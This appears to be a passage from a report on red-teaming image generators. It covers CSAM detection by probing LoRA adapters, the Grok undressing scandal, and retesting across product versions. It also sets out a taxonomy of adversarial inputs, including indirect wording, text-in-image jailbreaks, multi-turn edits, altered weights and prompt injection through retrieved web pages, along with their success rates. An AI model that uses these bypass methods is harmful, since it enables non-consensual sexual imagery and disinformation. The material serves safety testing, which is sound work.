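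Even an accurate miss rate for the classifier would not show how many abuse images reach users, because that also depends on how often the generator produces them. Suppose the classifier misses one abuse image in a hundred. If determined users could make the generator produce such an image on one attempt in ten, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed. If they could do so on only one attempt in ten thousand, about one in a million would. The developer cannot lawfully measure the generator's rate, so it does not know which case applies. Testing the classifier alone also does not show that the finished product sends every image through it.

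### Checking the training data

Developers can also search the training data with the same hash lists and classifiers and remove what they find. Removal is worthwhile in itself because each photograph of real abuse records a crime against a child, and it makes the generator less likely to have learned directly from such material. But the search will miss some images, and a generator trained on clean data might still combine lawful pictures of children with lawful adult pornography. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore say that filtering is not fully effective.

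*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) avoided the legal problem of testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by using a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The researchers filtered pictures of children out of the training data, but the filters missed some, and the resulting generator could still produce a child wearing glasses after a few more attempts. Because every picture was lawful, the researchers could count successes freely. Applying the result to CSAM requires assuming that generators combine sexual content with children in much the same way as they combine glasses with children. That assumption is reasonable as a basis for a warning about filtering, but too weak to support an estimate of how often a particular generator would fail.

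### An audit that produces no images

The press release of July 2026 announced a method that avoids generating pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, designed it for sites where people share modified image generators. Users often specialise an open-weight generator by training it further on a small set of pictures. The most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the changes in a small file called an adapter, which others can download and add to their own copy. Most adapters are harmless, such as those that teach a generator to imitate watercolours, but some offenders make adapters for producing CSAM.

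In Gaussian probing, the auditor loads an adapter into the generator it was made for, gives the generator a grid of random noise with no prompt, and lets it carry out its usual noise-removing steps. At each step, a program records the activity of chosen layers inside the network, without ever converting the result into a picture. The auditor repeats this for many noise grids and averages the records, so *m* grids and *T* steps give an average of *m* × *T* readings. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known type, then uses this average to estimate what kind of pictures the adapter was trained on.

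The researchers first tried this on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on safe pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography for three generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not use them as a shortcut. For comparison, they trained other classifiers directly on the adapters' weights. These also did well, sometimes better than probing, but they had partly learned to recognise particular image collections. In two of the three generators, probing responded mainly to the kind of content.

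This difference mattered when the researchers rescaled the weights of adapters from a public site. The chance of ranking a random pornographic adapter above a random safe one fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for the classifier that used weights, but rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for probing.

In the main experiment, the classifier had to separate adapters for CSAM from about 1,000 others. Authorised organisations kept the illegal adapters, and the researchers never possessed them or generated any CSAM.

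| Generator | CSAM adapters tested | CSAM adapters detected | Highest miss rate consistent with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | about 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | about 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | about 4% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes. If the method's true miss rate for such adapters were 15 percent, it would still detect 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that the adapters were independent and typical of those in circulation, which is hard to check because the researchers withheld details of the adapters' origins. The press release reports "100 percent accuracy", but Suriyakumar and colleagues say they do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

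The method also labelled some safe adapters as CSAM: under 1 percent for the two Stable Diffusion generators and 4.2 percent for FLUX.1-dev. It flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of the pornographic adapters, though some of these may have been correct detections of illegal training material.

False alarms could be a serious burden for a large site. If it received 10,000 adapters in a month, ten of them for CSAM, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about a hundred wrong flags along with the ten right ones. The method exists because moderators are not allowed to generate such images, so they could not settle doubtful cases that way.

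Other researchers have tried to get the same information from the weights alone. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, also from July 2026, examines the main directions in which an adapter changes the generator's weights. These directions reveal the subject of the training pictures across several datasets and generators, so the generator doesn't have to be run. If the method still works when people try to hide an adapter's purpose, it would be an alternative to probing that takes less computation.

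Neither approach replaces a red team. Gaussian probing detects whether someone trained an adapter directly on a category of images. It has not been shown to work on a complete generator without an adapter. It also does not cover adapters that become harmful only in combination, and it does not test whether a product's filters work. The press release describes the technique as a way to determine whether a model can produce CSAM, which is broader than what the researchers tested. That question remains open for a commercial image generator that the public can reach only through a website.

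### Terms of service and safe harbours

For most other harms, the obstacle is contractual. The terms of service for image generators commonly forbid users from requesting certain pictures or bypassing safeguards, and a red team does both. A developer can respond by closing the tester's account or threatening legal action.

People who test image generators can lose their accounts. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen (2024) showed that Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. They reported that Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again when he opened another account. The company then added a rule against using the service to try to infringe copyright, punishable by legal action or a permanent ban. The rule makes sense against people who want to sell the copies, but it applies equally to someone who wants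 to show that the generator makes them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. Because a company might favour friendly researchers, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Computer security has long had similar arrangements for people who report software flaws.

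Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about outside testing. A tester's requests look like an attacker's, and a general promise of immunity would let any attacker claim to be testing. Developers also limit abuse partly by suspending accounts quickly. An outsider's test may leave degrading images of real people on the developer's servers, or illegal images that the developer then has to report. And a researcher who publishes a working attack before the developer can fix the flaw puts other people at risk.

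Developers can address most of these concerns by requiring researchers to register in advance, use marked accounts, keep to agreed harm categories and report failures privately first. These conditions do not help if a developer never answers a request for permission. The request may simply have reached the wrong inbox, but the product still goes untested. Independent results accumulate for open-weight models, such as the five that Feffer and colleagues attacked in their main experiment, but remain scarce for some of the products that the public uses most.

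A developer can promise not to sue testers, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor will not bring charges, so a safe harbour would not make it lawful to generate CSAM. The British testing defence could protect an authorised charity from prosecution, but section 111 does not oblige any developer to give the charity access. To test a closed image generator for CSAM, the charity would need both the minister's authorisation and the developer's cooperation.

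## Input channels, products and versions

Teams test an image generator through a particular product, on a particular date, using the input channels that product offers. A system may refuse a request made through one channel but carry out the same request through another, so testers need a list of channels before they can say how much of the system they tested.

### The channels

Current image systems have eight main kinds of channel between them, though few products offer all eight.

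| Channel | What it carries | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Prompts and editing instructions | The user |
| Uploaded and reference images | A picture to change, or pictures whose subject or style the generator should copy | The user, or whoever made the picture |
| Masks and sketches | The area to change, or a rough drawing of the result | The user |
| Earlier turns | Previous requests, replies and pictures in the same conversation | The user and the system together |
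| Audio and video | Spoken instructions, recordings and clips | The user, or whoever made the recording |
| Retrieved web content | Pages and pictures that the system looks up while it works | The owners of the websites |
| Developer settings | The choice of model, the strictness of moderation, and standing instructions that a business adds to every request | The business that builds on the model |
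| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Anyone with a copy |

Earlier turns in a conversation are an input too, but they are easy to overlook because the user does not seem to be sending them. When someone asks for a small change to the last picture, the system's response depends on that picture and often on the whole conversation. Testers who open a new conversation for every prompt do not test what a long series of edits can produce.

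Retrieved web content is a newer channel for image systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) reports that the release added a mode that can research the web before drawing. The people who write those web pages may never use the product, so a threat model that covers only users omits them. Microsoft's red team describes the same danger in an assistant that summarises email. A scammer can target the user by sending an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant may follow because language models are poor at distinguishing a user's instructions from the material they are reading.

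Weights belong on the list of input channels because anyone with an open-weight model can change its behaviour by altering them, as makers of adapters do.

### A model and the products built on it

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that apps built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks.

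An attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product because one of the product's safeguards stops it. A product can also have flaws that are not in the model. In one operation, the team examined an app that used generative AI to process video. The app relied on an outdated version of a common program for handling video files, and a specially made file could have given an attacker access to the service's internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The app's developers updated the program and isolated it from the network.

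Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a similar case from outside Microsoft, in which researchers found they could reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces the service sent. The leak affected both GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, and fixing it required a safer way of transmitting the replies.

A single model's safeguards can work better on one input channel than another. The team tested a model that accepts text and pictures and replies in text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request came through the image input. A text-only test would have missed this flaw. How much the flaw matters depends on the product, since an app that reads every picture a stranger sends exposes it widely and an app without picture uploads doesn't expose it.

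Testers also need to know what a product is used for to judge how serious a failure is. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and an invented detail that is harmless in a story could be dangerous in a medical record.

A failure in one product is therefore better evidence about other products on the same generator than a clean result is. A forbidden picture shows that the generator can draw such pictures, so anyone who runs another product on it has good reason to check that product. A clean result may depend on a filter that the other product lacks. A clean result on the bare model is also incomplete evidence about a product, since the product may add web pages, earlier turns or standing instructions that the testers never supplied.

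Some good results do carry over. Microsoft did the final training of its Phi-3.5 language models in English only, and its red team then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals and resistance to attack transferred "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. But the team found this by testing, and left open whether the pattern holds for languages with less training text.

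### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At the start of 2026, people could use it inside the social network X, through an X account that answered public posts, and in a separate app and website. A new feature let users alter pictures on X. Fatimah (2026) reported on January 3 in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that people were using it on a mass scale to make images of undressed women and children.

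Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. An analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* found that Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period in late December.

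The same article reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to show people from photographs in revealing clothes. A team that tested only typed requests for nudity could have rated Grok fairly highly and missed the failure that became public, which required an uploaded photograph and a milder request.

X restricted the feature in stages. On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate and edit images, but the standalone app still let people generate pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The technology site TechSpot found that even on X, the change stopped only free users who made requests in public replies to the Grok account. Image editing remained available on X's desktop site and through another control in its phone app.

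In mid-January, X announced broader limits that also applied to paying users. It blocked edits worldwide that put real people in revealing clothing, and it blocked newly generated images of that kind where they are illegal. X said the location-based block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X". Matthews (2026) noted in the *Washington Times* that the announcement did not mention any measures on the standalone Grok site.

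Independent checks soon found gaps in the new limits. On January 15, staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could still edit pictures in ways they were meant to prevent. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics told *Wired* that Grok.com still produced photorealistic nudity that Grok on X would not produce.

The most systematic public test came from Reuters. After the new limits, nine of its reporters submitted prompts to Grok, many of which said that the person in the photograph had not consented. *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on February 3 that the chatbot still complied. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in a second round five days later. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters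 had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

Those numbers are weak evidence that Grok improved between the two rounds. If the prompts were comparable and independent, and nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten. The numbers are much stronger evidence that the limits had not fixed the chatbot. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so it was possible to refuse them.

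During the same period, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images as before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Two people testing "Grok" could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, since one who checked only the public account might have concluded that X had solved the problem, and one who checked the chatbot would have concluded that it had not.

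Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. Three days later it welcomed the new measures but kept the investigation open. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one of its questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. That question is sensible for a new editing feature, because an assessment of a chatbot that only answered typed requests would not have covered users' photographs of other people. Ofcom (2026) published a further update in October, but no regulator seems to have released results from its own tests. There also seems to be no public test of xAI's developer interface from those weeks, so it is hard to say how the restrictions affected apps built on the generator.

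### New channels in ChatGPT Images

A new Grok feature caused a public scandal. Most new features attract less attention, but they can still leave earlier testing incomplete.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) appeared on April 21, and Images 2.5 followed twenty weeks later, on September 8. A red team that finished a thorough test of Images 2.0 in August would have had about a month before people were using the newer version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people were by then making more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image tools. At that volume, a feature used for one image in a thousand would produce three million images a week.

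Several features announced with Images 2.5 change what can reach the generator. Users can draw inside ChatGPT with a tool called Sketch, and the system treats the drawing as a guide for the finished picture. Testers should not assume that these drawings go through the same checks as uploaded drawings, which were presumably possible before. Users can also place comments on a picture. A comment's meaning depends on its position, so a filter that checks only the text might misjudge it.

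Another feature lets people share the prompt behind a picture so that others can run it with their own photographs. The prompt and the photographs can then come from different people, although the kinds of data are the same as before. A person who uses a shared prompt may not have thought much about its wording, and the person who wrote it may never see the photographs. In the August team's threat model, one user probably supplied both the prompt and the photographs.

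Developers received two models, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare for most purposes and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst for more precise work. Test results for one are a reason to expect similar results from the other, but they don't replace testing it.

A new version can also make a safe result on an old channel out of date, because the improved model may succeed where the earlier one failed. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 makes people from reference photographs more recognisable and keeps earlier changes more consistent over a series of edits. If the August team had tried to fake a photograph of a colleague and recorded a safe outcome because the face came out wrong, the same attempt might succeed with the newer generator. Microsoft's red team noticed something similar in language models. Small models often cannot decode text in certain encodings, so attacks that depend on those encodings fail. A larger model may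 decode the text and carry out the request.

Running the same adversarial prompts on old and new versions, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5, is a good way to check whether an update has made things worse on the channels they share, but it cannot compare them on a channel that only the newer version has. OpenAI may well have tested sketches and comments separately, but the results for typed prompts do not cover those inputs.

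### The Brennan Center's repeat tests

Few organisations retest image generators after several months, so there is little direct evidence about how long results stay valid. Some of the best comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. It tested AI tools for election disinformation between February and August 2026 and repeated part of the work in October.

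In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden describes a study he co-authored on false claims that recur in American elections, such as rigged voting machines and fraudulent mail ballots. The researchers first presented these claims to six chatbots in writing, and all six disputed them, even under repeated questioning. The researchers then tried to get AI tools to make false evidence for the same claims. To see whether someone could do this on a large scale, they asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for the purpose. Most refused, but one complied. Every tool the researchers then tried produced at least some deceptive material, often very convincing. A test limited to the written questions would have missed this.

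In October the researchers reran their image prompts on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported real safety improvements at only one company. EconoTimes (2026), in *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, reported that products from two other companies had become easier to misuse and that the rest had changed little.

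| Product | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Made cartoon-style pictures or refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

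Three of the six products had changed noticeably in about six months, in different directions. A user who relied on the first results in October would have underestimated ChatGPT and overestimated Meta AI.

Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes another difference, between a slower and a faster mode of ChatGPT. In the first tests, the slower mode would make a fake government memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster mode removed it on request. By October OpenAI had closed this gap, and the faster mode drew the memo as a cartoon while the slower one refused altogether.

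The October results also show that one product can undo another's safeguard. One company's generator produced a requested scene but left out the detail that suggested fraud. When the researchers uploaded that picture to a second company's product, the second product added the missing detail. Testing each product separately with typed prompts would miss this failure, because it occurs when the first product's output is uploaded to the second.

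The repeat tests cannot show exactly what caused each change. OpenAI released Images 2.5 between the two rounds, and in October it announced that ChatGPT would turn deceptive election pictures into cartoons. Either the new generator or the new safeguard could have affected the results, although the cartoons suggest the safeguard did. A change based on a single picture could also be due to chance. If Meta AI had complied with half of all requests for an executive order throughout the year, one attempt in April and one in October would produce a refusal followed by a success a quarter of the time. Repeating each prompt many times on both dates would largely settle whether chance explained the change.

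Other testers got different results within days. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, found that ChatGPT first drew a cartoon, as promised, but produced a realistic picture after a follow-up request. A reporter at CNET, another technology site, had made a similar follow-up request about a different scene and received a refusal. Gemini, which the Brennan Center thought had become easier to misuse, refused Pearl's request. One or two attempts by each reporter are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the ChatGPT safeguard could fail in a second turn.

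At the end of October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, tested OpenAI's new image generator and found that it produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). This is compatible with the Brennan Center's favourable result for OpenAI, because fake pictures of candidates and fake evidence of ballot fraud are different harms, and a safeguard may detect one much better than the other.

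These cases don't establish how long a test result generally stays valid. The changes at Gemini and Meta AI could have come at any time between the two rounds, and Grok's rules changed twice within a week. A result is safest to use when it is reported with the product, model version, mode, account type, country and date. Grok's restrictions depended on whether users paid and where they were, so account type and country can determine whether a test succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that a fix can introduce new risks, which is a reason to repeat old tests after every fix.

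### Channels and products in an imaginary system

Suppose a company builds one image model and offers it as a chat app, a photo editor, an interface for developers, and downloadable weights. Before release, a red team sends typed prompts to all four, using the default settings and starting a new conversation each time. In the table below, "Empty" marks an available channel that the team did not test, and a dash marks a channel that the product does not have.

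| Channel | Chat app | Photo editor | Developer interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Uploaded and reference images | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Masks and sketches | – | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Earlier turns | Empty | Empty | – | – |
| Audio and video | Empty | – | – | – |
| Retrieved web content | Empty | – | – | – |
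| Developer settings | – | – | Empty | Empty |
| Weights | – | – | – | Empty |

The team could truthfully say that it tested every product, even though it filled only 4 of the 18 existing cells and never gave the photo editor a photograph.

Two of the empty cells may have had some coverage. Some typed prompts may have led the chat app to search the web, but the team did not choose or record the pages it found. The developer interface ran with only one combination of settings, the one a business with unusual needs is most likely to change.

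If the company later adds a sketching tool to the chat app, the table will gain a fifteenth empty cell. If the same update replaces the generator, the three "Tested" entries for the company's own services will describe a version those services no longer run. The fourth entry will still apply to people who downloaded the old weights.

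## Classes of adversarial input

An image generator's text box can receive an open request for a forbidden image, a disguised version of that request, or a harmless request that happens to produce a harmful image. Each needs different safeguards, so a list of the channels a team tested does not show which kinds of failure it looked for.

An adversarial input is one that leads a system to produce an output its developer forbids, or one that a tester tries for that purpose. It need not come from someone hostile. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) calls a prompt "implicitly adversarial" if it triggers an unsafe image for reasons that are not obvious.

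The table sorts eight classes by the channel they use, the knowledge of the system they require, and whether the user means harm.

| Class | Channel | Knowledge required | Does the user mean harm? | Safeguard it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly forbidden requests | Typed text | None | Yes | The generator's training and the prompt filter |
| Indirect wording | Typed text | Some experience of what the system refuses | Usually | The prompt filter |
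| Innocent prompts | Typed text | None | No | The generator's training and the check on finished pictures |
| Small pixel changes | Uploaded images | Usually the weights of this model or a similar one | Yes, though the person who uploads the picture may not know | The way the model reads pictures |
| Text inside images | Uploaded images | Little | Sometimes | Checks on uploaded pictures |
| Harmless parts, harmful together | Text and images together | Little | Sometimes | Checks that consider all the inputs at once |
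| Harm built up over several turns | Earlier turns | The system's previous answers | Sometimes | Checks on the whole conversation |
| Altered weights | Weights | A copy of the weights | Usually | Whatever safeguards training put into the model |

### Plainly forbidden requests

Requests in this class state openly what the user wants and vary only in subject. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used such requests to test five open-weight generators with the external filters switched off. They had a language model rewrite news captions as openly harmful prompts. Eight annotators then rated 1,500 generated pictures, with at least four votes on each.

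Of the pictures made from gory prompts, 89.2 percent showed violence. The rates were 47.6 percent for sexual content, 46.0 percent for hate speech, 43.6 percent for stereotypes and 34.5 percent for self-harm. These figures count even mild examples as harmful. They suggest that the generators' training did little to prevent violent pictures and somewhat more to prevent the others, although a generator may also fail to produce a harmful picture because it lacks the ability to draw it.

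Filters change the results considerably. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) reports tests of undisguised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open-weight generator, with one filter at a time. The share of prompts that still produced a risky picture was 2 percent with a keyword filter, 19 percent with a classifier that checks the prompt, and 67 percent with a classifier that checks the finished picture. The picture classifier let through 14 percent of explicit pornography but 84 percent of weapons. A team that tested only undisguised prompts would rank the keyword filter first, though a user can avoid it by choosing other words.

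### Indirect wording

One class of adversarial input rewords a prompt without changing the picture the user wants. This tests whether a filter recognises what a prompt means or only the words it contains. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, a paper from December 2025, found that text filters worked best against openly sensitive wording. Defences inside the generator reduced the success of attacks more consistently, because they act on the generation process.

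Training a model to refuse a subject can change how it responds to particular words without removing its ability to draw that subject. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this using feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The researchers first taught a model to connect a rare expression with feet, then trained it to refuse image prompts that mentioned feet or used a similar term. The model still drew feet when a prompt contained the rare expression.

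Quaye and colleagues collected failures of this kind from the public. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried prompts on a website that returned up to 12 pictures from five generators. Participants looked for prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-and-picture pairs. Five professional raters checked each pair.

Automatic classifiers detected unsafe pictures much more reliably than unsafe prompts. They missed about 69 percent of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, but only about 14 percent of the unsafe pictures. The participants had chosen prompts that looked safe, so the classifiers would probably do better on ordinary traffic. This difference is still a good reason to check finished pictures as well as prompts.

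A public collection reflects the people who contribute to it. One participant supplied more than a third of the pairs, and visits to the website suggest that very few people in Africa took part. Participants labelled 407 pairs as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the raters agreed on only three of them. Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds explain much of this disagreement. If so, a small panel of raters may discard real failures that its members do not recognise.

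For half of the pairs, the participants reported using no concrete attack. They wanted the generator to fail but could not name a trick that had caused the failure.

### Innocent prompts that yield harmful pictures

An ordinary prompt may produce a picture containing nudity or gore. A prompt filter cannot prevent this because the prompt is harmless, and suspending accounts would not help because the user has done nothing wrong. The developer must therefore rely on the generator's training and the check on the finished picture.

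A scope limited to malicious users, like the one in the statement for the imaginary image editor, leaves out this class. A clean result from that test would not show how the system handles a request from a user who wants a birthday card. Most users probably mean no harm, and they make many pictures. At the volume of OpenAI's image tools, one failure per million pictures would mean about 3,000 failures a week.

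*ART* (automatic red-teaming, 2024) was an early attempt to automate the search for such failures. One model wrote prompts meant to look safe, and another examined the resulting pictures and suggested changes. The researchers collected 255 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. Four text detectors classified 87.56 percent of those written for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as safe. The researchers made five pictures from each safe prompt, using different random seeds, and counted the prompt as a success if any of six image detectors flagged at least one picture.

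By this measure, 56.25 percent of all prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63.31 percent on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. For comparison, 6.27 percent of 255 ordinary photograph captions succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The higher figures do not mean that most innocent requests go wrong, because ART gave its prompt writer a kind of harm to aim for and let it revise its prompts for fifty rounds. The captions are closer to ordinary use. The detectors raised at most 24 flags on the 1,240 pictures made from them, flagging no more than about 2 percent of the pictures. The researchers thought that oversensitive detectors explained many of these flags. They had also left out the filters that a product would normally add, though in smaller case studies they still obtained some unsafe pictures from the commercial products DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

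In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026), Ma, Han and colleagues looked for implicit vulnerabilities, which they define as flaws that a prompt can expose even though its text appears benign. They started with 330 safe prompts, 30 for each of 11 kinds of harm. An automated system revised each prompt over 20 rounds and generated three images per round. A prompt succeeded if it passed OpenAI's text moderation tool and a judge found at least one of its images harmful.

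On FLUX.1-schnell, an open-weight generator, the success rate was 58.7 percent with one automated judge, 49.6 percent with another and 1.2 percent with a third, which covers a narrower range of harms. The model behind the highest figure had also guided the search, so the search had in effect been optimised against that judge. Three people then reviewed a sample of 220 pairs. A majority confirmed 11 percent, and all three confirmed only 2 percent.

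The reviewers applied a stricter test than the software because they also had to agree that the prompt looked benign. In the automated results, "benign" means only that a text filter did not flag the prompt. Some prompts printed in the paper explicitly describe bloody or frightening scenes, and anyone who types one can expect an unpleasant picture. Many of the automated successes may therefore be plain requests for such pictures that the filter missed.

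The system did find real weaknesses. Under the same conditions, a majority of the reviewers confirmed 11 percent of its pairs on FLUX, compared with 5.5 percent of ART's. It also worked on a commercial service, the Stable Diffusion API, which used its own moderation to accept or reject prompts. The two main automated judges counted 50 percent and 38 percent of the prompts on that service as successes.

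Searches like these can show that a seemingly harmless prompt produces a harmful picture, but they don't measure how often ordinary users will get one. To measure that, a team needs to run prompts that resemble ordinary use, with many random seeds. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used unaltered news captions as a control, and these are a fairly close but still rough substitute for what people actually ask generators to draw. Of 250 pictures made from the captions, annotators found stereotypes in 3.2 percent, hate speech in 2.0 percent, sexual content in 0.8 percent and violence in 0.4 percent. On this evidence, demeaning stereotypes may be the most common harm that innocent users encounter.

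### Altered pictures

An attacker can also leave the prompt alone and change the uploaded image. In one class of attack, a program adjusts the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the model misreads the image or stops refusing. The program usually finds these changes from a model's internal calculations, which requires access to the weights. To attack a closed product, the attacker therefore usually has to prepare the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the product.

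An adversarial image optimised against one model often doesn't work on another. Earlier research found this in 16 open models that take in images and answer in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested adversarial text on the same models and found that it could transfer, especially between models built on the same family of language model. When altered images fail to break a closed product, the reason may therefore be only that the testers lacked the right model weights to optimise against.

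Placing text inside an image requires no such access. This class tests whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same request when it appears as text in an image. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests in this form. An automated judge rated the attack successful on 0 percent of requests for GPT-4o, 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, 29 percent for Gemma-3-4B and 73 percent for GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

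All five models answer in text, and newer versions have replaced some of them. The results show how chat models respond to images, and image-editing models may respond differently.

### Combinations and conversations

Two inputs that are harmless separately, such as a colleague's portrait and a mild editing instruction, can together produce a forbidden image. For this class, testers vary how the inputs relate to each other to check whether the safeguards consider them together.

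In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of requesting a forbidden picture matters. They wrote 781 descriptions of such pictures and turned each into four tasks: a single typed prompt, an edit of one picture, a composition of several pictures, and a series of edits. They designed each part to look safe on its own. Three AI models judged the results, and their scores agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample.

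GPT-5 produced a harmful picture for 26.4 percent of the typed prompts and 34.8 percent of the compositions. The target was the same in both tasks, so a team that tested only typed prompts would have underestimated the risk.

A user can make a picture harmful through a series of requests for small edits. Such a series tests whether the safeguards check the whole conversation, or at least each new picture. GPT-5 failed in 31.3 percent of these conversations and Gemini 2.5 in 53.9 percent. OmniGen2, an open model, failed in 17.4 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for typed prompts. It may have been safer in conversation, or it may have been unable to follow the edits. A tester can find out which by checking whether the model completes equally long series of harmless edits.

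### Altered weights

In this class, testers train the model further and check whether the safeguards built into its weights survive. The prompt may stay the same.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL with Juggernaut-XL, a version that online users had trained further and advertised as able to make sexual images. On sexual prompts, annotators found sexual content in 32 percent of the original's images and 50 percent of the altered version's. With 50 images from each model, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen. In a larger set of images that no annotator saw, a moderation tool that rarely raised false alarms flagged 10.6 percent of the original's images and 32.6 percent of the altered version's.

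Altering the weights was not necessary, however. FLUX.1-dev, which nobody had modified, had the highest rate of all at 66 percent.

### Hard cases

Some inputs fit more than one class. A harmless family photograph can become a hateful meme when someone adds a caption. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) replaced the words in harmful images with a positive phrase and kept 971 harmless counterparts. Because the harm in these images depended on the words, a check that looked only at the scene would have trouble telling the two sets apart.

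The classification depends on whether the generator or the user adds the caption. If the user asks the generator to write it into the picture, the request belongs to the class of inputs whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together, and a monitor can examine the result. If the user adds it later in another program, the generator never receives the caption. No test of the generator alone could detect that failure, and a scope statement should specify whether it counts.

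Chat products raise a related problem because they can supply the caption themselves. *UnifiedAttack* (2026) is a set of requests chosen because a generated picture would make the written answer more harmful. Testers who judge the text and the picture separately could find both acceptable. *COMIC* (2026) points out that an uploaded picture may look benign until the user asks the model to extract or translate some of the writing in it.

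Other prompts have a harmful purpose but ask for pictures that look ordinary, such as a forged record or a diagram of a hazardous procedure. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 current generators, which refused an average of 2.45 percent. Specialised safety detectors checking the finished pictures caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of a harmful sample. A general-purpose model that checked separately for each harmful use caught up to 90.8 percent, with no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures. The harm was therefore visible in the pictures, but the specialised detectors had mostly not learned to recognise it.

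The border between altered pixels and writing is also unclear. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that patterns resembling text appeared in images optimised to work on several models.

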